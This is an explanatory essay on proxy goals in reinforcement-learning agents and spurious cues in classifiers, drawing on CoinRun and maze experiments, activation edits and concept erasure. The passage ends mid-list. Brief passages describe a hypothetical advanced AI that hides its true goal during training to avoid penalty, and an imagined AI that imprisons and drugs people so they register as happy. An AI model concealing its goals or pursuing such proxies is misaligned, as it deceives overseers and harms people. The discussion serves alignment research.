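# Proxy goals in agents and spurious cues in classifiers, and what removing a feature changes

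## Classifiers, agents and the training correlations that mislead them

A spurious cue is a property of the input that a machine-learning system relies on and that predicts the right output in its training data but not in general. In the standard example, a program that sorts photographs of animals may answer "cow" because of the grass rather than the cow. Agents, which are systems that take actions, can go wrong in a related way. An agent that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level may still head for the end after someone moves the coin. Reaching the end is then a proxy goal, an outcome that coincided with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

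Proxy goals in agents and spurious cues in classifiers both come from correlations in the training data. A classifier's reliance on a spurious cue can be repaired directly by deleting the misleading property from the network's internal calculations. The effect of the same deletion on an agent is much less clear. It might stop the agent from heading for the wrong place, or only from detecting something on the way there. Most of the evidence comes from small neural networks that play two simple games, one about a coin and one about a maze. Understanding it requires a little knowledge of machine learning and the rules of the games.

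### Classifiers and the cow on the beach

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list. Its builders train it on examples whose labels they already know instead of writing its rule by hand. They start with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, and run it on the examples. A training procedure repeatedly shifts the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the errors, until the errors are few. The builders then test the classifier on held-out examples, which they set aside at random from the same collection before training.

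*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures, most of the cows stand in pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

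Nobody ran that experiment, but the idea comes from a real study. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how a commercial image tagger labelled three photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach scene, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another they included "mammal" but not "cow". Because three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, the paper also measures the effect using wildlife cameras at fixed spots in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at the spots where it had trained and 41% wrong at new ones, though the new spots differed in lighting as well as background.

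Suppose that every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. Two rules then fit the photographs perfectly, one based on the animal's shape and the other on the colour of the ground. Held-out photographs from the collection can't show which rule a classifier has learned, because both rules give the same answers on those too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. Which predictor it returns can depend on incidental choices. They found that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, could produce predictors with different shortcuts.

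They distinguish this from a case in which the cue does improve the training score. Photographs of skin lesions sometimes show surgical ink where a doctor had already judged the lesion cancerous. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a network that ignored the ink would do worse in training. In the cow example, shape alone is enough to get every answer right, and training does not determine which rule the network learns.

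Variation in the training data would help to identify spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two batches of photographs from different countries, one with 80% of its cows on grass and the other with 90%. The link between cows and grass differs between the batches, but the link between cows and their shape stays the same. They roughly define a spurious correlation as one that we do not expect to hold in the future as it held in the past.

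### Layers, channels and edits

The networks are convolutional, a design for images. An image of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, enters the network as 12,288 numbers, which are transformed in stages called layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies the nearby numbers by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, with large values wherever the image matches the pattern in the weights. A layer does this with many grids of weights. Each output grid is called a channel, and the numbers in it are called activations. Later layers repeat the operation on channels instead of pixels, so they can respond to whole objects. A channel keeps the layout of the image, so it can serve as a rough map of where something is.

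*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a maze-playing network with 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total.

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations do not: the network computes them afresh for every image, in one sweep from input to output known as a forward pass. An experimenter can interrupt that sweep. The simplest edit overwrites one activation with a chosen number, or sets a whole channel to zero, and lets the remaining layers carry on from the altered values. It is also possible to copy in activations from a forward pass on a different image, which Mini and colleagues call resampling. Or one can work with differences. They run the network on a maze with its cheese and on the same maze without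 it, and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a difference $d$. In a later run they replace the activations $A$ with

$$A' = A + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the difference and $\alpha = +1$ adds it. A difference that serves this purpose is a steering vector.

These edits leave the image and the weights unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the edited activations. (An experimenter who wants a permanent deletion can instead change the weights that read from a channel.) But the edited activations may form a combination that no real image would produce and that the later layers were not trained on.

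A represented feature is a property of the input that activations encode and later layers use. Removal means deleting such a feature, for instance by zeroing or subtracting it.

### Agents and what they maximise

At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which usually assigns a probability to each available action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

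Later rewards normally count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview by Kevin Murphy, defines the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by hurrying. The value function $V(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it goes on following its policy.

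Agents use these quantities differently when choosing an action. A model-based agent has a model that predicts the state and reward that will follow each action, and it can use this model to search through possible futures before it acts. A value-based agent learns $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and picks the action with the highest value, so it doesn't need to search. In an actor-critic agent, the actor is the policy, which turns an observation directly into action probabilities. The critic estimates value, and *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes it as supplying the feedback that improves the actor.

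Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a common way to train an actor-critic agent. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe it as a loop. The current actor plays for a while. The critic's estimates then serve to score each step by how much better things went than expected, and the basic ingredient of that score is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

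the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. Training makes actions with a positive score more probable and actions with a negative score less probable. It also removes the incentive to shift any probability by more than about 20% in one round, which keeps the updates from running away. The critic's own estimates move closer to the returns that followed, and the actor plays again.

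A PPO agent uses its critic only for scoring during training. Once trained, it chooses actions using its actor alone, so discarding the critic's output would not change its moves. This is true of the maze and CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), but their actor and critic share one stack of convolutional layers. The critic's errors therefore helped shape those layers during training, and editing the layers can alter both outputs, though only the actor's output moves the character.

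### The rules of CoinRun and the maze

Both games belong to Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates the levels at random, so an agent cannot get far by memorising a few of them. In every game the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games.

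CoinRun, a platform game in the style of Sonic the Hedgehog, is older than the rest of the set. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms, all deadly. Only the coin brings a reward. The level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or has used up 1,000 steps. The image is centred on the character and shows only the nearby part of the level. The 2018 version also shows the character's velocity as two small squares in the upper left corner. The Procgen version omits these squares, which makes the game much harder because an agent without memory must choose its action from a single still frame.

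Langosco and colleagues used a version in which the coin gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.999. According to the 2018 estimate, an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so the coin's discounted value at the start is about 9.5 in the quickest levels and about 6.1 in the slowest. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, they placed it at a random location that the character could reach.

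In the maze game, the agent is a mouse that receives a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the image shows the whole maze. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. Procgen normally puts the cheese anywhere in the maze, but Langosco and colleagues restricted it to a region in the top-right corner during training. They trained 15 networks, one for each region size from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues mainly study the network trained with the 5 by 5 region. At test time, the cheese can again be anywhere.

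These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the mouse's paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same, then split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

CoinRun training leaves open where the agent should be going, much as the photographs left open what makes a cow. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" produce the same behaviour in every training level. They match even step by step, because the coin is off the screen for much of a level and an agent seeking it has to run right to find it. Taking the coin also ends the level, so the agent never stands at the far end with the coin still lying somewhere else. PPO learns only from the rewards and the critic's estimates of them, and either rule would earn the same rewards. Other rules are also candidates,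 such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, which Langosco and colleagues mention.

Procgen's developers intended new levels to test whether an agent had learned a general skill. The layouts vary a great deal, and Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 of them, but the coin is always in the same place relative to the end of the level. An agent could therefore pass the test by learning either to reach the coin or to reach the end. Which rule it learns then depends on the inductive bias of the network and its training method, meaning their tendency to arrive at some solutions before others. The two rules lead to different behavior once the coin is moved. An agent that still runs and jumps well but passes the coin by on its way to the end shows goal misgeneralization, because it keeps its skills but uses them toward an unintended goal.

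CoinRun rewards the agent only for getting the coin, as its designers intended, so the reward is not the source of the problem. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, distinguish this kind of problem from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. They also describe a more worrying case, in which two hypothetical advanced systems would behave alike in training. One does what its designers intend, and the other wants something else but knows it would be penalised for showing it. The second system would match the first by concealing its goal, whereas in CoinRun the two goals lead to the same behaviour only because of where the coin is placed.

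For the maze network trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 region at the corner, the cheese's position is less closely correlated with the corner itself. A mouse that always stopped at the exact corner square would often miss the cheese, so training does favour going to the cheese, at least near the corner. Training doesn't determine what the mouse should do about cheese in the rest of the maze.

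## What separates an input cue from a target of action

A mouse that turns left at a junction, with cheese somewhere to the left, might be heading for the cheese. Or the network controlling it might only have learned to associate cheese on the left of the picture with the action "left", in which case the cheese is an input cue, like the grass in the cow photographs. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires a maze in which they lead to different moves.

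A cue is an attribute of the present input on which the output depends. The test for a cue is to change the attribute, hold the rest of the input fixed and see whether the output changes. If repainting the grass as sand changes a classifier's answer from "cow" to "camel", the colour of the ground was a cue. This definition involves only the present input and the output, not anything that happens afterwards.

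A target is a property of future states, such as "at the cheese" or "at the right-hand end of the level", that explains why an agent chooses one action over another. It need not be a place, since some agents head for whatever has a particular colour. If the cheese is the mouse's target, the mouse goes left at one junction and right at the next because those moves lead to the cheese. An agent shows evidence of having a target when it takes a new route after the old one closes, accepts drawbacks to reach the target, and stops or turns to something else once it arrives.

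The definition of a target used here concerns only the pattern of behaviour, but psychologists often require more. Heyes and Dickinson count an action as goal-directed only if the animal shows that it knows how the action leads to the outcome and that it in some sense wants that outcome. Their criteria appear in *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour.

The same thing can be both a cue and a target. An agent without memory can find the cheese only from the picture it currently sees, so if the cheese is its target, the cheese in the picture must also be a cue. Showing that the mouse's moves depend on the cheese pixels is therefore not enough to show whether the cheese is its target.

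### Moths, thermostats and fixed sequences of keys

Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects around lights in the field and tracked four kinds of moth and dragonfly in a tent with a single lamp. Although moths seem to seek lamps, the insects rarely flew at the lamp and mostly circled it at right angles to the light, with their backs tilted towards it. Flying insects keep their backs to the brightest part of the scene, which for most of their evolutionary history was the sky, and this reflex helps to keep them upright. The reflex banks them into a continuous turn beside a lamp and flips them over directly above one. When the researchers pointed an ultraviolet bulb upward at a white sheet stretched overhead, insects flew along underneath the sheet and did not fly to the bulb or cluster around it.

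So the lamp is a poor candidate for the target of the moth's flight. The moth uses brightness as a cue for "up", and near a lamp that cue is spurious, for much the same reason that grass is a spurious cue for cows. The example is a useful warning because a proxy goal isn't needed to explain the flight, even though the moth acts and its path winds around a single object.

A thermostat seems closer to having a target, since it burns fuel to hold a room near a set temperature and switches the heater off when the room reaches it, but it has only one means of doing this. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was too cold, and the room would get colder. They define an agent as something that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different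 effects, so the thermostat alone does not qualify. The thermostat together with its designers does, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

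A memorised key sequence involves neither a cue nor a target. Someone who has memorised the key presses for a video game level can finish it blindfolded, and so can a program that replays them. No change to the picture alters the presses, so if someone adds a wall, the character runs into it and then performs the rest of the sequence from the wrong place.

A policy that always presses "right" is simpler still, though in an empty corridor it would look like a determined effort to reach the far end. The CoinRun agent does more than this, since it gets past saws and chasms. Even so, its behaviour could come from a standing tendency to press "right", plus jumps that nearby hazards set off. Or it could come from a target, such as being as far right as possible. A level in which the only way forward began with a few steps to the left would help to separate these, provided that the whole detour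 fitted on the screen. With only the standing tendency, the agent would push against the dead end. With the target, and enough skill, it would turn back. (Whether it would stop at the end wall is another question, which Langosco and colleagues examined by making the wall permeable.)

### Going out of the way

In the detour test, an experimenter places a suspected proxy so that the agent must leave its best route to reach it. If the agent runs into a coin while moving right, that doesn't show whether it is pursuing coins. If it goes back for a coin it has already passed, coins are probably among its targets. The experimenter can then move the coin further away. The longest detour the agent will make roughly indicates how much it values the coin relative to its other targets.

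Langosco and colleagues observed detours in a third game, Keys and Chests. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, and each chest it opens uses up one key. It is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return.

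That is good evidence that keys had become a target. But the game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. An agent whose target was having keys would have no reason to do this, because it already had them. This behavior seems more like a tendency to approach anything that looks like a key.

Pursuing a proxy goal can also make an agent miss reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a small grid world where an agent earns reward by eating apples while monsters chase it. The agent can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. During 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster, after which the shields had no use. Agents trained on short episodes kept collecting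 shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes, which picked up shields at about the rate of a randomly moving agent once the monsters were gone.

A detour is evidence of an agent's goal only if something makes the detour necessary. Developmental psychologists control for this when they study how infants interpret other people's actions. One experiment in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* shows infants an agent that goes around a wall to an object but swings out much further than the wall's width requires, so the path no longer makes sense as an efficient way to reach the object. The corresponding check for a game-playing agent is to compare its path with the shortest one.

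Procgen's mazes make that comparison easy because they have no loops. After the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, each step along one route lengthens the mouse's path to the other destination. The path to the cheese also often leads away from it at first, around a wall, so a mouse that simply moved in the direction of the cheese would get stuck in the first dead end.

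### Spoiling the food

Psychologists face the same problem with rats and mice, and they test for it with an experiment called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter takes the lever away, makes the food unattractive, and then returns the lever. If the animal was pressing in order to get the food, it should now press less. If it presses as much as before, psychologists infer that the sight of the lever triggers the press, and they call the action a habit. The experimenter gives no food during this final test, because the animal could otherwise taste the unattractive food after pressing and learn from that to press less.

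*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an early outcome devaluation experiment from 1981. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let one group eat pellets and made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. In the final test, the rats that had come to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the comparison group.

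The amount of training can affect whether an animal works less for a reward it has tired of. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press for a chocolate or vanilla drink, with either two or seven days on the final training schedule. Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for. Before another, it had the other flavour, so it was full both times but tired of its own flavour only once. The mice with two days on the final schedule pressed less after filling up on their own flavour, while those with seven days showed no significant difference between the tests.

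The researchers then changed what the lever did. The drink now came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks. Suppressing activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habits, made such mice sensitive again to both changes.

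A negative result in these tests is hard to interpret. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Making the rats ill after they drank the sucrose immediately reduced the second action. The first action fell only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test. An animal may therefore keep working for a devalued food because it has not yet learned how bad the food has become. Long training also does not reliably produce habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which actions remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

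It isn't obvious how to devalue an outcome for a neural network. The maze agent's input image shows where the cheese is but not how much reward it gives. If an experimenter changed the reward for cheese from 10 to −10, the agent would keep running to it until someone retrained the network, because rewards affect a PPO agent only through training. By the psychologists' standard, everything this agent does is habit. Yet it can reach its destination in mazes it has never seen, by routes it has never taken, so its behavior is much more flexible than a lever press triggered by the sight of a lever. Something can therefore be a target, in the sense used here, even if its value to the agent can't change without retraining.

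This is true of one type of agent. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a lever-presser that has both processes. When its food became poisonous (the reward changed from 1 to −1), it responded to the change after moderate training but not after extensive training, as animals often do.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and can observe the reward it has just received. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent steered around obstacles to keep up with this partner, repeatedly lost reward, and did far worse than a random policy. Staying with the partner looks like a target by the test of new routes, but the agent kept following despite bad results. Its training partner had always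 been right, so it may never have had the chance to learn to stop following after a loss.

### Is a policy just a classifier?

A sceptic could accept all of these observations and still deny that they involve anything more than cues. The argument goes like this:

1. A policy is a function from observations to probabilities of actions.
2. A classifier is a function from inputs to probabilities of labels. If the labels are actions, a policy is a classifier. (CoinRun's would have 15 labels.)
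3. After training, the weights are fixed. If the agent also has no memory, only the present observation can make a difference to what it does.
4. Any attribute of the present observation that makes a difference to the output is a cue.
5. Everything that guides the agent is therefore a cue, and its "goal" is one more input dependence.

The first four statements are true of the maze and CoinRun agents. Kenton and colleagues even supply some support for the conclusion, since on their account a trained policy is not, in general, an agent. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Choosing "right" gets the cheese with probability

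$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and choosing "left" gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. The two figures change places, and a mouse that knew about the ice would choose "left". A frozen network with no way to see the change would go on choosing "right". Only retraining would alter its choice, so Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as the agent.

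The argument's last step is weak. A list of cues may not explain the behaviour, even though everything that influences the action passes through the present observation.

One difference is that an agent's actions help determine its later inputs, while a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. If someone moves the maze mouse back six squares, the next picture shows its new position, and the mouse can set off again from there. As a result, it tends to end up in the same place from many starting points. If someone instead shows the same network a shuffled set of maze pictures and only records its answers, that tendency disappears, although every cue works exactly as before. A target is a property of the policy and its environment together, so a description of the policy alone won't include it.

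Knowing an agent's target also lets an observer predict its behaviour in new conditions. If the mouse is heading for the corner, an observer can say which way it will turn in a new maze. A list of cues could do this only by giving the right turn for every arrangement of walls, and the shortest way to write that list is "whichever way leads to the corner". Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Without searching ahead, its policy network is purely reactive but still plays at a high level. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while the statement that it is trying to win at Go is very short.

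These replies cover the occasional slip and changes that show in the picture, such as new walls, but not a lasting change that the agent can't see. If an experimenter swapped the "left" and "right" controls, for example, a memoryless mouse would keep walking away from its target. Reactive agents can therefore have targets, but only over some range of conditions, and finding that range takes experiments.

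The sceptic is also right that a habit can look like a goal when there are only a few tests. A memorised key sequence looks like expert navigation when it is replayed on the level it was learned on. Nor do the replies show that the network stores a description of its goal that an experimenter could find and delete. It may store one, but evidence for that would have to come from inside the network.

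### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues turn the choice between these two kinds of description into a calculation, which they adapt from Orseau and colleagues. A "device" is a fixed rule that gives a response to each input. An "agent" is a system that acts so as to maximise some reward function, perhaps with mistakes. The evidence is a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what happened in an episode. Its probability under each hypothesis is an average over all the candidates of that kind:

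$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over reward functions and $d$ over devices, and the $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities, the weight that each candidate gets before anyone sees the trajectory. These sums are the agent mixture and the device mixture. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

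$$P(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

They define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if, in a test environment that differs from training, its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. The same framework can be used to estimate which goal $R$ the policy is pursuing, since the probability of $R$ given the trajectory is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

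Orseau and colleagues first tested the method on paths through a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. It classified running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of a device. It classified going straight to a balloon as the behaviour of an agent, and did the same for a path that took 66 steps to reach one when 36 would have been enough. When the candidates included agents that change their goals, the method clearly classified a path that switched from one balloon to another as an agent's. Without those candidates, it classified the path as a device's.

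Langosco and colleagues scripted four types of path on a 20 by 20 grid. In the first, the goal stays where it was in training and the path goes straight to it from a random start. In the misgeneralizing type, the goal has moved but the path still leads to the old location. The capability failure type imitates a policy that has memorised one route. It wanders at random for 50 steps unless it crosses that route, which it then follows to the end. The robust type goes straight to the goal wherever it is.

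| Type of path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The gap for the misgeneralizing path is 15.9, so the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. For the capability failure, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of a device.

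These results show that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They provide little evidence about trained networks, because a script produced the paths. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define. For CoinRun and the mazes, they relied on watching where the agents went.

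The devices in the grid were also weak competitors, because each one responds only to the type of square in front of it. A stronger competitor is a device that has a move stored for every square on the grid, which could reproduce any path that never visits a square twice. If all such tables are equally probable in advance, the stored move matches the observed one with probability 1/4 at each new square, which adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ to the table's penalty at each step. Naming one of 400 squares as the goal adds a single penalty of $\ln 400 \approx 6.0$. Allowing for an unknown rate of mistakes, as Orseau and colleagues do, adds $\ln(T+1)$ to the goal's penalty for a faultless path of $T$ steps, if each step has a single best move. For 20 steps, the total penalty is about 9.0 for the goal and 27.7 for the table. For 4 steps, it is 7.6 for the goal and 5.5 for the table. The table is therefore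 the better explanation of a very short path, but the goal is better once the path is long enough.

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the flow as well as any agent could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They prefer to change the world and see whether the behaviour changes too. Both approaches are useful for game-playing agents, because an experimenter can generate new levels and see which description fits the agent's paths through them.

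The answer still depends on which goals and devices the experimenter chooses to compare. Other measures involve similar choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) defines its measure relative to a given utility function or class of utility functions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses the ratio between the probability of getting the policy from a sampling method that favours reward-seeking policies and the probability of getting it from a less goal-directed method. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internal activations. That may be true in general, but it is less of a worry in CoinRun and the mazes, where the candidate goals are few and concrete, and the practical question is whether "the corner" or "the cheese" better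 predicts the mouse's next turn.

### A broader definition and a disputed word

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without reward functions or trajectories. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, one can view that behaviour as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

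Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter than Langosco and colleagues' in one respect. A CoinRun agent that had lost the ability to reach a relocated coin would not qualify, because Shah and colleagues would count that as a failure of capability. The definition is much looser in other respects, since the model needs no internal representation of a goal and does not have to be trained by reinforcement learning. One of their cases is the language model Gopher, which was given a prompt with ten worked arithmetic examples. Each example had exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with a question about the value of 6. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering.

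The definition of a proxy goal has also been extended to image classifiers. One example is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, because its makers had deliberately chosen only wolf pictures with snow. Under the extended definition, its goal was to detect snow. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them would presumably have the goal of detecting grass, which erases the difference between a cue and a target. The wolf classifier does detect snow well, but it doesn't act to bring about a future state. It has no route to snow that could be blocked, and it never gives anything up to get closer to snow. Grouping these cases makes sense for cataloguing how ambiguous training data can mislead a network, and more varied data can help with all of them. Anyone who means to edit the network needs the narrower concept of a goal, because deleting "snow" from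 a classifier raises no question about where it will go afterward.

Some people dislike the word "misgeneralization". *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay on an online forum, describes two imaginary AI systems that both seem to be making people happy during training. One has a concept of happiness that is wrong in extreme cases, and once powerful enough, it locks everyone in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other had a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, that happened to balance out as pleasant behaviour during training, but it never pursued happiness. The essay calls the word misleading for both systems, and more so for the second, which had no concept of happiness to extend wrongly. It compares the second system to a primate that invents condoms. Natural selection favoured the primate's ancestors for leaving descendants, but the primate was never trying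 to have as many descendants as possible.

Another complaint is that "misgeneralization" implies the network missed a natural, correct generalization, when the training data fitted the intended rule and the learned one equally well. The usual defence is that "mis-" refers only to what the designers wanted, as when a programmer says her software did the wrong thing. The term also may not cover the system with the faulty concept. If that system was rewarded for making people happy, and drugged people register as happy, the fault would lie in the reward. The system would still be earning a high reward, and Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a low one.

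The CoinRun agent is closer to the system that never pursued happiness, because its training levels never required it to treat the coin as a target. An agent that runs past a coin may lack the goal of reaching coins, rather than have a mistaken idea of where they are.

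## What removing a spurious feature does to a classifier

The effect of removing a feature is easier to judge in a classifier than in an agent, because a classifier only outputs a label. The edit has worked if the classifier now labels the photograph of the cow on the beach "cow" and the other photographs keep their correct labels. The basic edit is a projection. Researchers have also applied it to a CoinRun agent, where it is less obvious what should count as success.

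### Projecting out the background

One layer's activations for a photograph can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Networks often represent a property such as "grass in the background" as a direction in this space, with grassier photographs lying further along it. An experimenter can estimate the direction by subtracting the average activations for photographs without grass from the average for photographs with grass. The experimenter can also train a linear probe, which predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activations, and use the probe's weights as the direction.

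If $v$ is the direction, the projection matrix is

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{|v|^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Multiplying the activations $a$ by $P$ gives

$$Pa = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{|v|^2}\, v.$$

The dot product $v \cdot a$ measures how far the photograph lies along $v$. The subtraction sets this to zero and leaves anything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

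A toy classifier has two activations. The first, $c$, is +1 for the shape of a cow and −1 for the shape of a camel. The second, $s$, is +1 for a grassy background and −1 for a sandy one. The output layer computes a number called the logit, $z = c + 2s$, which gives the background twice as much weight as the shape. The function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ then turns the logit into the probability of "cow".

For a cow on a beach, $c = +1$ and $s = -1$. The logit is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the probability of "cow" is 0.27, so the classifier predicts "camel". The background direction is $v = (0, 1)$, and projecting it out replaces $(c, s)$ with $(c, 0)$. The logit is now +1 and the probability of "cow" is 0.73, so the classifier predicts "cow" without being retrained.

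Removing the background feature makes the classifier less confident about ordinary photographs. The probability for a cow on grass falls from 0.95 (a logit of 3) to 0.73, because the grass was evidence for the correct label.

### Least-squares concept erasure

In the toy example, the experimenter already knew the background direction. Suppose she instead estimates it from training photographs, half of them of cows, in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, so that shape and background have a correlation of 0.9. Most of the photographs with grass show cows, so the difference between the averages for grass and sand points along $(0.9, 1)$, which is almost as much shape as background. Projecting out that direction leaves the cow on the beach with a logit of −0.84 and lowers the cow on grass from 3 to −0.04, so the classifier now gets both wrong. A balanced set of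 photographs, with as many cows on sand as on grass, would have given her the background direction.

Even a good direction may not be the only one that reveals the background. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this by training a linear probe, projecting out its direction, and repeating the process with a new probe on what is left. Elazar and colleagues used it in 2021 for amnesic probing, which deletes a concept from a language model to test whether the model was using it. But the repeated projections can remove much besides the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used the method to delete information about parts of speech from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still identify parts of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

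Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed only 17 dimensions. It works in three steps:

1. Whiten the activations, which means recombining and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.
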